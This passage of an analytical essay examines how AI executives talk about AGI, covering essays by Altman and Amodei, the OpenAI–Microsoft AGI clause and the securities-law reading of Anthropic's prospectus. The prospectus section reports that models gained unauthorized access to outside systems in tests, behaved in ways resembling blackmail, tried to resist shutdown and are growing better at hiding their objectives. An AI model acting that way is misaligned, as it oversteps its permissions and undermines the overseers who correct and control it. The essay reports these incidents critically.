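Both men also present AGI as inevitable. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to an Intelligence Age, and says the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone walks it, so the image hides that particular companies and investors decided to build this technology. Amodei makes a moral argument that basic intuitions about fairness and cooperation lead toward democracy and Enlightenment values, that "this is where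 humanity was already headed", and that AI can get us there sooner. This can make people who object to AI seem to be objecting to progress.

Altman presented his predicted future as inevitable, but Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported that he also called for cheaper computing power, said AI would need a lot of energy and chips, and warned that wars could break out if AI stayed scarce. Something that depends on a building program isn't inevitable, but describing AGI both ways suits a company raising money, because it makes AGI sound certain enough to invest in while still requiring the investment.

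The third move is to fit risk into an optimistic frame. Altman mentions job losses, says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and compares today's workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody misses. Amodei takes limits more seriously and lists five: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the complexity of some problems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Barkett accepts the list as real analysis but thinks it mainly serves to make predictions based on speculative assumptions look calculated.

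The last technique is to imply that the company is indispensable. Neither man discusses revenue, market share or his obligations to investors. They use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the company, and the problems they describe seem to call for exactly the technology their companies make. Amodei ends by saying that we can play "some small role in making it real". According to Barkett, a company doesn't have to advertise itself if its chief executive can describe a future that no one could reach without the company.

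### Checking the reading against the essay

Barkett's case against Amodei depends on the claim that Amodei's hedges don't limit his predictions, but some of the hedges in the essay limit them considerably. Barkett quotes Amodei as being open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Amodei says he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Amodei then explains that experiments take an irreducible amount of time. Barkett also describes the predicted speedups as ranging from 10 to 1,000 times, but 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years is a speedup of only 100 to 200 times.

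The political predictions are even more tentative. Amodei writes that a successful strategy by democratic countries "could optimistically lead to" an "eternal 1991", which Barkett reads as a projection that liberal democracy will triumph permanently. Shortly before that, Amodei calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He sees no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy in the way he thinks it favors health. He also describes growth fast enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within ten years, but calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". These hedges pass Barkett's test because they narrow the claims they accompany.

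The evidence that Amodei makes Anthropic look indispensable is also mixed. Amodei names the company four times, once in the acknowledgments, not twice as Barkett says. Barkett also says that neither essay mentions competitors, but Amodei praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and thanks the winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, two of whom work at DeepMind, "for showing us all the way". This praise seems to weaken the case that he is implying the world needs Anthropic in particular, although the essay still makes AI companies as a group look necessary.

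Other passages support Barkett better than some of those he chose. Amodei says outright that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because market forces drive it. Under the heading "The opt-out problem", he compares people who refuse AI's benefits to the anti-vaccine movement. He rejects coercing them but hopes that better scientific understanding will persuade them. His strategy for democracies involves "scaling quickly" while keeping chips from their adversaries, and he doesn't consider that democracies might decide to go slower. Close reading is good at finding such omissions, which Barkett calls foreclosure, meaning that an alternative drops out of the discussion without anyone having argued against it.

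### Signals to investors

A simpler explanation for such essays is that they are signals to investors and regulators. When Altman published his, Siegler asked in *An AI Call to Arms* why he had chosen that moment. Possible reasons included a coming breakthrough, the launch of OpenAI's o1 model, a funding round of more than $6 billion and some free time after weeks of fundraising.

Barkett accepts this reading but thinks that writing such an essay also gives an executive a new role, as steward of humanity's future. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only public relations, but if the role itself leads executives to write them, companies will keep writing this way whatever they disclose. He therefore recommends public forums in which companies would have to appear as businesses and openly defend their own interests.

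Barkett's evidence that the role matters is the resemblance between the two essays. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, differ over risk and have reasons to sound different, yet their leaders made the same moves. But the two cases aren't independent, because Amodei used to work at OpenAI and his essay came out second. Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that rivals in a young industry can all gain by promoting the same future. He also admits that he has no comparable company whose leader avoided the moves. He calls that absence informative because no other company occupies quite the same position, but without such a company to compare, nobody can tell what the position contributes.

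Amodei's later writing offers a partial test of whether his position dictates his optimism. In January 2026 he published a sequel about what could go wrong, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as written to jar people and provoke a public debate. He had the same job at the same company and still said he was optimistic, but risk was now his main subject. The two essays probably differ in large part because he set out to do different things in them. He says at the start of the 2024 essay that he is sketching a world in which everything goes right, so its optimism is poor evidence of what his position compels him to write.

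### Deep hype

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves covers more speakers in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, drawing on blog posts, interviews, testimony and company documents, but he doesn't explain how he selected them. He uses "deep hype" to mean long-running promises to transform civilization that are so open-ended that almost nobody can check them now. He finds nine areas of uncertainty that keep these promises open-ended. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

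Belsunces argues that promoters benefit from each kind of vagueness. When the date is uncertain, they can present AGI as close enough to need money now without having to answer for its absence. People fill the gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that pass for facts because scientists and engineers talk about them. He considers AGI the largest of these today.

Belsunces says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but his evidence is thin. He cites predictions such as Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Amodei's "as early as 2026" and a 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about 2030. These dates come from three different people, so they don't show that anyone's forecast shifted, and he doesn't match them to funding rounds. He also places the March 2023 pause letter six days after Altman's Senate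 testimony, which took place in May, almost two months after the letter.

A more basic problem is that nearly everything counts as deep hype, including promises and warnings, early dates and late ones, so it is hard to see what an honest forecaster could have said to avoid the charge. Belsunces also writes that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He therefore starts from the view that the forecasts are false, and readers who doubt this have less reason to accept his account of their purpose.

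### Words with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine individual words in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings. Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from the richer meaning the public hears but can retreat to a narrow technical one if anyone objects. LaCroix and his coauthors call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

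LaCroix and colleagues give "reasoning" as one example. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reported that language models did better on hard problems if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The title says that the technique elicits reasoning, but the body of the paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'". Companies then took up the word in their technical reports. Another example is "agent", which to an engineer can mean a program that repeatedly generates text, calls other software and stores the results, but to most other people means someone with intentions who can be held responsible. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history, and object only to how easily speakers switch between the two senses.

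They don't accuse these speakers of lying. They count a use of language as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely endorses one of the meanings. Their examples are therefore evidence about what the vocabulary does for AI companies, but they don't establish what anyone in those companies believes.

The same analysis applies to Jensen Huang's remark to Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI". Headlines used the term in its broad sense, but Huang could fall back on the narrower sense in Fridman's test about a billion-dollar company. Amodei does almost the opposite. He complains that "AGI" has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", uses "powerful AI" instead, and defines it by a list of properties. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could run as millions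 of copies. Readers can hold him to that list, though he also condenses it into a more memorable phrase, "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is harder to check.

A charge of glosslighting requires a gap between a word's everyday meaning and what the system does, and that gap can close. GPT-6 Astra, which solves research-level mathematics problems, comes much closer to what most people mean by "reasoning" than the models of 2022 did, regardless of how it works internally.

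### Which criticisms depend on what AI can do

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) examines what a dozen common stories about AI assume and whether current research supports them. The stories include that AI is autonomous, that it is objective and that it will cause mass unemployment. He presents this as a spotlight on the debate and doesn't attempt a systematic survey.

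Rehak wrote that language models are built to mimic styles of writing and that "nothing else is possible with this technology", which the results of 2026 contradict. His argument about politics holds up much better. Before anyone can ask AI to end world hunger, people have to decide whether canceling debts, rewriting trade treaties or giving food away is acceptable, and who will pay. They would still have to make those decisions if AI were more capable. He makes a similar point about climate change, where governments already have enough information to act and mostly lack the will. These political arguments are a stronger reply to Eric Schmidt's defense of data centers than the claim that AGI is impossible, because they apply even if Schmidt is right about the technology.

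O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further than the others by drawing conclusions about motive. He calls executives' warnings "politics masked as predictions" and says the way they draw attention away from present harms is "neither accidental nor benign". His own history of the idea makes this harder to accept. He traces it from the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which supports Krueger's point that the fear is older than the companies. Barkett is more careful and says the contradiction he sees in Amodei's essay is not evidence of bad faith.

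### Larger collections

An author who reads only a few texts can pick phrases that suit their argument. Counting words across many documents makes this harder, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale study of AI discourse as still a small field. Some of the work it reviews is about the press, including an analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI along with hope for benefits in areas such as health care.

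*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies this approach to OpenAI, using 424 web articles and 180 research publications that the company produced between 2015 and 2025. "Safety" and "risk" dominate the web articles, rising sharply after 2022 and peaking in 2024, while "ethics" is extremely rare throughout. The research publications change focus more often, from policy in the late 2010s to safety and risk by the early 2020s, and more recently to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. They also keep regulation and governance fairly distinct, whereas the web articles group many different concerns under "AI safety".

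This gives a rare comparison of how one company addresses two audiences. Safety is also prominent in OpenAI's technical papers, where one would expect less of it if the company talked about safety only to reassure the public. That is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the papers are also public and help with recruiting. The rise in safety talk after 2022 is harder to interpret. ChatGPT, released that November, brought OpenAI many more customers and much more attention from lawmakers, but the systems were also becoming more capable. Both a strategist and a worried engineer would have had reason to write about safety more often.

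A large collection of documents can still leave out relevant material. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines 539 official documents in which the world's largest companies discuss the risks of AI. It excludes product announcements and most interviews and speeches, which is sensible for establishing official positions, but Huang and Brockman used those formats to announce that AGI had arrived.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) covers 14 texts, two each from seven executives and investors, including both essays that Barkett studied. Hassabis and Elon Musk are missing because neither had published an eligible text. They mostly speak through interviews, podcasts and social media, so studies of essays may describe only executives who write them. A better test of whether AGI talk is strategic would be to count how often executives mention AGI in all these settings and check whether the number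 rises before their companies raise money.

### How a true forecast would read

The four moves are evidence of strategy only if strategic speakers make them more often than sincere ones do. A researcher with no company to fund might have believed in 2024 that AGI was near and would do more good than harm. She would probably have placed AI in the history of technology, admitted the dangers, said that the benefits outweighed them, and tried not to sound like a crank. Barkett treats Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" as a way of making business decisions look like a law of nature, but the phrase was also true. A chief executive's silence about revenue and investors may be more revealing, but a sincere chief executive might also leave them out because the essay was about something else.

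Barkett objects to the authority that Altman and Amodei gain from their essays, but he doesn't claim that they are wrong about AGI. His objection doesn't depend on how a sincere outsider would write. However, readers who cite the four moves as proof of hype need to compare these essays with ones by sincere outsiders.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how three camps present AI's future as inevitable, using one founding text from each. The camps are people who worry about existential risk, accelerationists who want AI developed faster, and critical scholars, represented by the Distributed AI Research Institute. If critics with no AI models to sell also present the future this way, the habit isn't unique to corporate strategy. One text per camp is too little to measure a difference, and essays from other industries would help. If the heads of fusion companies make the same rhetorical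 moves as AI executives, those moves probably have more to do with raising money for an unfinished technology than with AGI. The most useful texts would be old essays by executives whose private messages have since come out, because researchers could sort the essays by what the writers believed.

None of this would show whether the essays persuade anyone. Barkett concedes that his method can't measure how audiences respond, and describes the two essays only as attempts to establish a shared vision. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) isn't about AGI, but it uses a method that isolates the effect of wording. It rewrote transcripts of companies' calls with investors, keeping the figures the same but making the language more optimistic, more technical or more focused on risk. It then ran each version through a model trained to predict analysts' forecasts, so any change in the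 prediction came from the language. Someone could rewrite "The Intelligence Age" in the same way, removing the reference to the Stone Age or adding a paragraph about OpenAI's need for capital, and test the versions on real investors.

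## Contracts and stock-market filings

Nobody can sue Altman if the predictions in "The Intelligence Age" come true late, but one careless sentence in a contract or share offering can cost a company billions of dollars. For almost seven years OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft in which valuable rights depended on whether AGI existed. In October 2026 Anthropic described the dangers of its technology under rules that let investors claim damages for a misleading statement. Lawyers check every line of such documents, so the wording gives some idea of which claims about AGI a company will stand behind.

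### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The prefix "pre-AGI" mattered because of a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) follows the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The clause suited OpenAI's stated mission as a nonprofit, which was to make AGI benefit everyone rather than one company. Microsoft would have kept its shares but lost its license to the technology it was building products on.

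The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which described systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That is adequate for a mission statement, but a contract also has to specify which work counts and who measures performance. By 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end the other party's rights by applying a definition that neither party could measure.

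OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the year before, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made commercial sense because Microsoft was one of those investors and could not lose its rights until OpenAI was able to pay what it owed. But it is a very strange definition of AGI, since a mediocre chatbot with a hugely profitable advertising business might meet it and a machine that did all of humanity's science for free would not. The parties could also have disagreed about whether the test had been met, because it required only the ability to generate the profits, which would have to be forecast.

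In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify this. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) named neither the panelists nor the definition they would apply. The new terms also reduced what Microsoft would lose, because its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030.

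| Terms | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The charter had the only public definition | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | The same rights |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel would verify it | Exclusivity, revenue share and rights to research methods |
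| From April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The last row is based on an April 27, 2026 announcement. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and *The Verge* both took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Only two months earlier, the companies had said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

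While the clause was in force, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Executives who used the word purely for advantage would therefore have had a strong reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI never triggered the clause, but it also had reasons not to. It needed Microsoft's money and data centers, and a declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit. In January 2025, Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but not that it had built it. The contract gave him a reason to avoid the stronger claim, whether or not that was why he chose those words.

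The April deal is also weak evidence about what OpenAI expected. Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended if a panel had declared that AGI had arrived. If OpenAI had been confident of getting that decision within months, it would have wanted a lot in return for giving up that provision. It did get concessions, including a cap on the total payments and the freedom to license its technology to others, but it also lost the revenue share that Microsoft had been paying it. Because so many terms changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much either side valued the AGI provision alone.

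### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". His other remarks were more guarded. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by Frederic Lardinois in *The New Stack* in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel" that its era has begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

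Under the October terms, a formal yes to the reporter's question would have sent the matter to the panel and put Microsoft's revenue share at stake. By September, Brockman could say yes personally and decline to say it officially without contractual consequences. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. It isn't obvious which definition they should have used. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the charter's test of economically valuable work. Altman had used the looser version in an essay in February 2023, so OpenAI didn't invent it for the launch.

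Altman's own view of the term is harder to establish. According to 吴, he said shortly before the launch that AGI was irrelevant marketing, but this is a paraphrase in Chinese and so a poor guide to his exact words. An earlier CNBC interview is a firmer source. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term", because different people and companies define it differently. That complaint is correct, but it was also convenient, since OpenAI was then renegotiating its contract with Microsoft and had reason to make the word seem less important. A year later Siegler observed that both Altman and Brockman were describing Astra as the model people might look back on as the arrival of AGI, a prediction that can't be checked yet.

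Huang had a plainer interest in declaring AGI's arrival on September 8, because praising OpenAI's Astra also promoted Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of those chips and that another 400,000 were on the way.

Huang is nevertheless a useful comparison, because Nvidia was never a party to the AGI clause. He had already made the claim to Lex Fridman in March 2026, before the clause ended and months before Astra existed. Neither event can explain that first remark, so the claim seems to have carried little risk for him all along. Brockman's announcement, by contrast, came after both of its likely causes. The April deal had removed the contractual penalty for the claim, and OpenAI had Astra, a much better model that made the claim plausible. Both causes probably contributed. If the contract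 had been the only obstacle, he could have made the announcement in May. If the model had been the only reason, he could have named a test that Astra had passed and made the declaration official.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares and had submitted a confidential draft of its offering documents in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. US law restricts companies from promoting their shares before they file publicly, but it allows ordinary product news. A personal remark at a product launch is easier to defend under those rules than an official announcement that the company has achieved its founding goal. Siegler, who thinks AGI has become a marketing term, doubts the remark was even good marketing, given the growing public backlash against AI.

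### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Most of the statement is a prospectus, which describes the company to buyers and lists, under "risk factors," what could harm their investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26.

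Journalists had been looking forward to Anthropic's stock-market filing. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) drafted some mock risk factors. The State of AI, a news site, argued more seriously that for five years existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a statement about it.

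The most quoted passage in Anthropic's filing begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The concerns are that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, above all if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Anthropic adds that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", either because their aims differ from what people intended or to preserve themselves. It concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before.

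Other passages describe past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

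Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, appears as both a danger and a plan. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counts nine safety risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, six of them about AI itself, and lists recursive self-improvement among the subjects. Anthropic warns that with models contributing to its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so a model with hidden aims could corrupt the work meant to detect them. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic says its ability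 to measure their alignment may decline.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the same process at the center of the business plan. In his reading, Anthropic intends to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic thus warns investors that it could suffer if this process outruns its safeguards, and also if the process doesn't happen. Both warnings can be true, but together they make it hard to treat the first as a reason to expect restraint.

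The length of Anthropic's risk factors is a poor measure of alarm. Mills puts them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. The second-longest section in Mills' comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk out of 335 for Anthropic and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and also has an AI business. Much of Anthropic's section covers the usual risks for a large technology company, such as losing staff or depending on a few customers, along with less usual ones such as its dispute with the Pentagon and its hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

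### Extreme, or played down?

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, which do not normally mention human extinction, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing's passage on existential risk gives no number and attributes the concerns to unnamed people. Someone who read only that passage could conclude that Anthropic was reporting a debate among experts. Both descriptions of the filing are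 accurate, but Mowshowitz's is more useful for judging sincerity because it compares what one speaker tells different audiences.

The softer wording counts against the popular theory, which Marx defends, that companies predict disaster mainly to impress investors. If the theory were right, the prediction should be boldest in a prospectus, which is written for investors, but Anthropic's was vaguer than its chief executive is in public. Someone at the company seems to have thought that buyers would not welcome a plain statement that AI might well kill them. Legal caution is another explanation, since future plaintiffs could use such a statement as evidence, but it also gives little reason to think that predicting extinction attracts investors.

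A milder danger, one that a careful company could manage, does help to sell the shares because it makes such a company valuable. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders say that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" and that the company exists in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company attracts business customers by stressing safety.

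In September, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear to investors in the filing that it won't do most of this unless the rest of the industry takes part. That is consistent with Amodei's appeal, but people who heard only the appeal may have thought Anthropic was more willing to act alone.

### What the law can punish

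How much these statements count as evidence depends on what would happen to Anthropic if they were untrue. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company can't defend itself by proving that it investigated carefully, though its directors and banks can.

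Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a buyer later sold at $60 and sued successfully, the damages would be $23 a share, minus any part of the fall in price that Anthropic could trace to other causes. The offering was 1.127 billion shares, so a large fall could expose the company to claims of tens of billions of dollars.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. By that standard, a prospectus should mention even a small chance that the company's main product will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would have had trouble defending a prospectus that omitted this risk once its chief executive had publicly estimated it at 10% or more.

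In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label them as such and add meaningful warnings. It also protects a forecast if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the safe harbor doesn't cover forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Those forecasts still have some protection under an older doctrine, which has courts read a forecast together with the warnings around it. A federal appeals court applied this doctrine in 1993 to bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the court found that it also gave so many specific warnings that no reasonable investor could have been misled.

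A company's legal liability for a stated opinion depends partly on whether the opinion was sincere. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Buyers can sue if the company did not hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about its basis made the opinion misleading. An executive with a motivated belief is therefore fairly safe, because the court will not consider whether he would still hold it if he owned no stock.

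The vaguest statements carry the least legal risk. Courts dismiss some of them as puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Welcome to the AGI era" would probably count as puffery if it appeared in an offering, and AGI suits such statements because it has no agreed definition. A company that invents a test score, however, has made a false statement of fact. In 2024 the SEC penalized two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. Investigators could check those claims because they were about what the firms were already doing.

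| Kind of statement | Example from Anthropic's prospectus | When buyers could win a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Past or present fact | Four models gained unauthorized access to outside systems | It is false or leaves out something important |
| Opinion | Anthropic believes that AI will transform every sector of the economy | Anthropic didn't believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
| Forecast | AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" | It misleads even when read with the warnings |
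| Puffery | AI is among "the most consequential technologies in human history" | Almost never |

Assurances about safety are harder to classify. After an explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued because the company had repeatedly told them that it put safety first. A federal court refused to dismiss those statements as puffery, and the case settled for $265 million. Anthropic attracts customers by being careful, so its reassurances may carry more legal risk than its other statements.

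### Why warnings are cheap

Section 11 compensates people who paid too much. A company that hides a danger may push its share price up and then owe damages when the danger becomes known. If it exaggerates a danger, it will if anything push the price down, and buyers who got a bargain have nothing to recover. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add a warning and little reason to delete one. (An exception is possible in AI, where an exaggerated danger may imply an exaggerated capability and so raise the price. It would be a difficult case to bring.)

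A rough calculation with invented odds shows how small a risk can be and still justify a paragraph of warning. Suppose Anthropic saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI accident that would cut the share price by about $35 and lead to a successful lawsuit, with damages of about $40 billion across the whole offering. If a clear warning would halve those damages, it would be worth 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $40 billion, or $20 million. Anthropic itself sold about 1.1 billion shares, so the warning would be worth more than it lost the company unless it lowered the price by more than about two cents a share. Investors who had been hearing Amodei's warnings for years were unlikely to react even that much.

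A company that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 4 would include this warning, but so would an unworried company. In Spence's terms, the warning does not separate the two. If 99% of sincerely worried companies in Anthropic's position would include it, and 95% of unworried ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.04. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company was worried should raise that estimate to 51%.

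A warning about extinction, however, would be of little legal use if extinction happened, since nobody would be left to sue. The lawyers mainly need warnings about accidents that investors survive, such as a cyberattack by a rogue model or a panic that leads to strict regulation. Anthropic included those too, warning, for instance, that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping rules. The sentence about humanity mostly protects the company from the charge that it told investors less than Amodei told everyone else.

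SpaceX also sells AI, and its head, Musk, has warned for years that AI might destroy civilization. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing. If companies wrote these warnings only for legal reasons, SpaceX's risk factors should have looked more like Anthropic's. AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, which may explain some of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that Anthropic had some choice about how much to write, and that its culture, its brand, or both led it to write more.

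Warnings can also hurt a company outside securities law. If an Anthropic model harms someone who then sues, their lawyers can quote the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete as evidence that it knew. Anthropic also tells investors that losses from a catastrophic accident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover, which might concern regulators. But the warnings did not frighten investors away, though the shares might have sold for more without them. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that the shares were priced at $83. The earlier range had been $70 to $78, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, and the final price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering closed two days later and came to about $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, based on the share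 count published by Anthropic (2026).

The disclosures of past events are the better evidence. Courts have become wary of companies that present a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had referred investors to general warnings about security without revealing that it had found a flaw exposing users' data. In 2023 the same court allowed a similar case against Facebook over the misuse of data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Anthropic took the safer course by writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Whether or not it was worried, Anthropic would have had no reason to invent break-ins by its own models and would have run a serious legal risk by hiding them. The disclosures are therefore good evidence that its models sometimes do dangerous things,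 though they reveal little about what its leaders feel.

Going public also allows shareholders to sue over misleading statements in Amodei's future essays and interviews, although they would have to show that he intended to deceive or was reckless. Anthropic also gains a safe harbor for forecasts, which it lacked during the offering. An executive who makes a forecast on a call with investors can refer them to the written risk factors for the necessary warnings. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors will therefore make it legally safer for the company to issue optimistic forecasts.

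OpenAI has published no comparable document, and as of November it did not plan to go public until 2027. When it does, its earlier drafts will be public too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that begins with a confidential draft must make every draft public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The same rule applied to Anthropic, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also added new text about AI safety in an amendment. Comparing the successive versions of Anthropic's filing could show whether the sentence about humanity was originally in the active voice. The SEC also releases its staff's letters to companies, normally no sooner than 20 business days after an offering takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Those letters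 may show which warnings the company volunteered and which the SEC asked for.

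## What insiders say in private and on leaving

Executives write prospectuses and essays for investors and the public. Someone who only pretends to believe in AGI can stop pretending in private, so private messages are a good place to look for insincerity. Many of OpenAI's early messages are now public because Elon Musk sued the company.

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its founding mission and profited from doing so. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The Free Press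 Journal reported that Musk said he would appeal and objected that no one had ruled on the merits. The jury indeed never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict doesn't help readers interpret the founders' messages.

### What the founders believed

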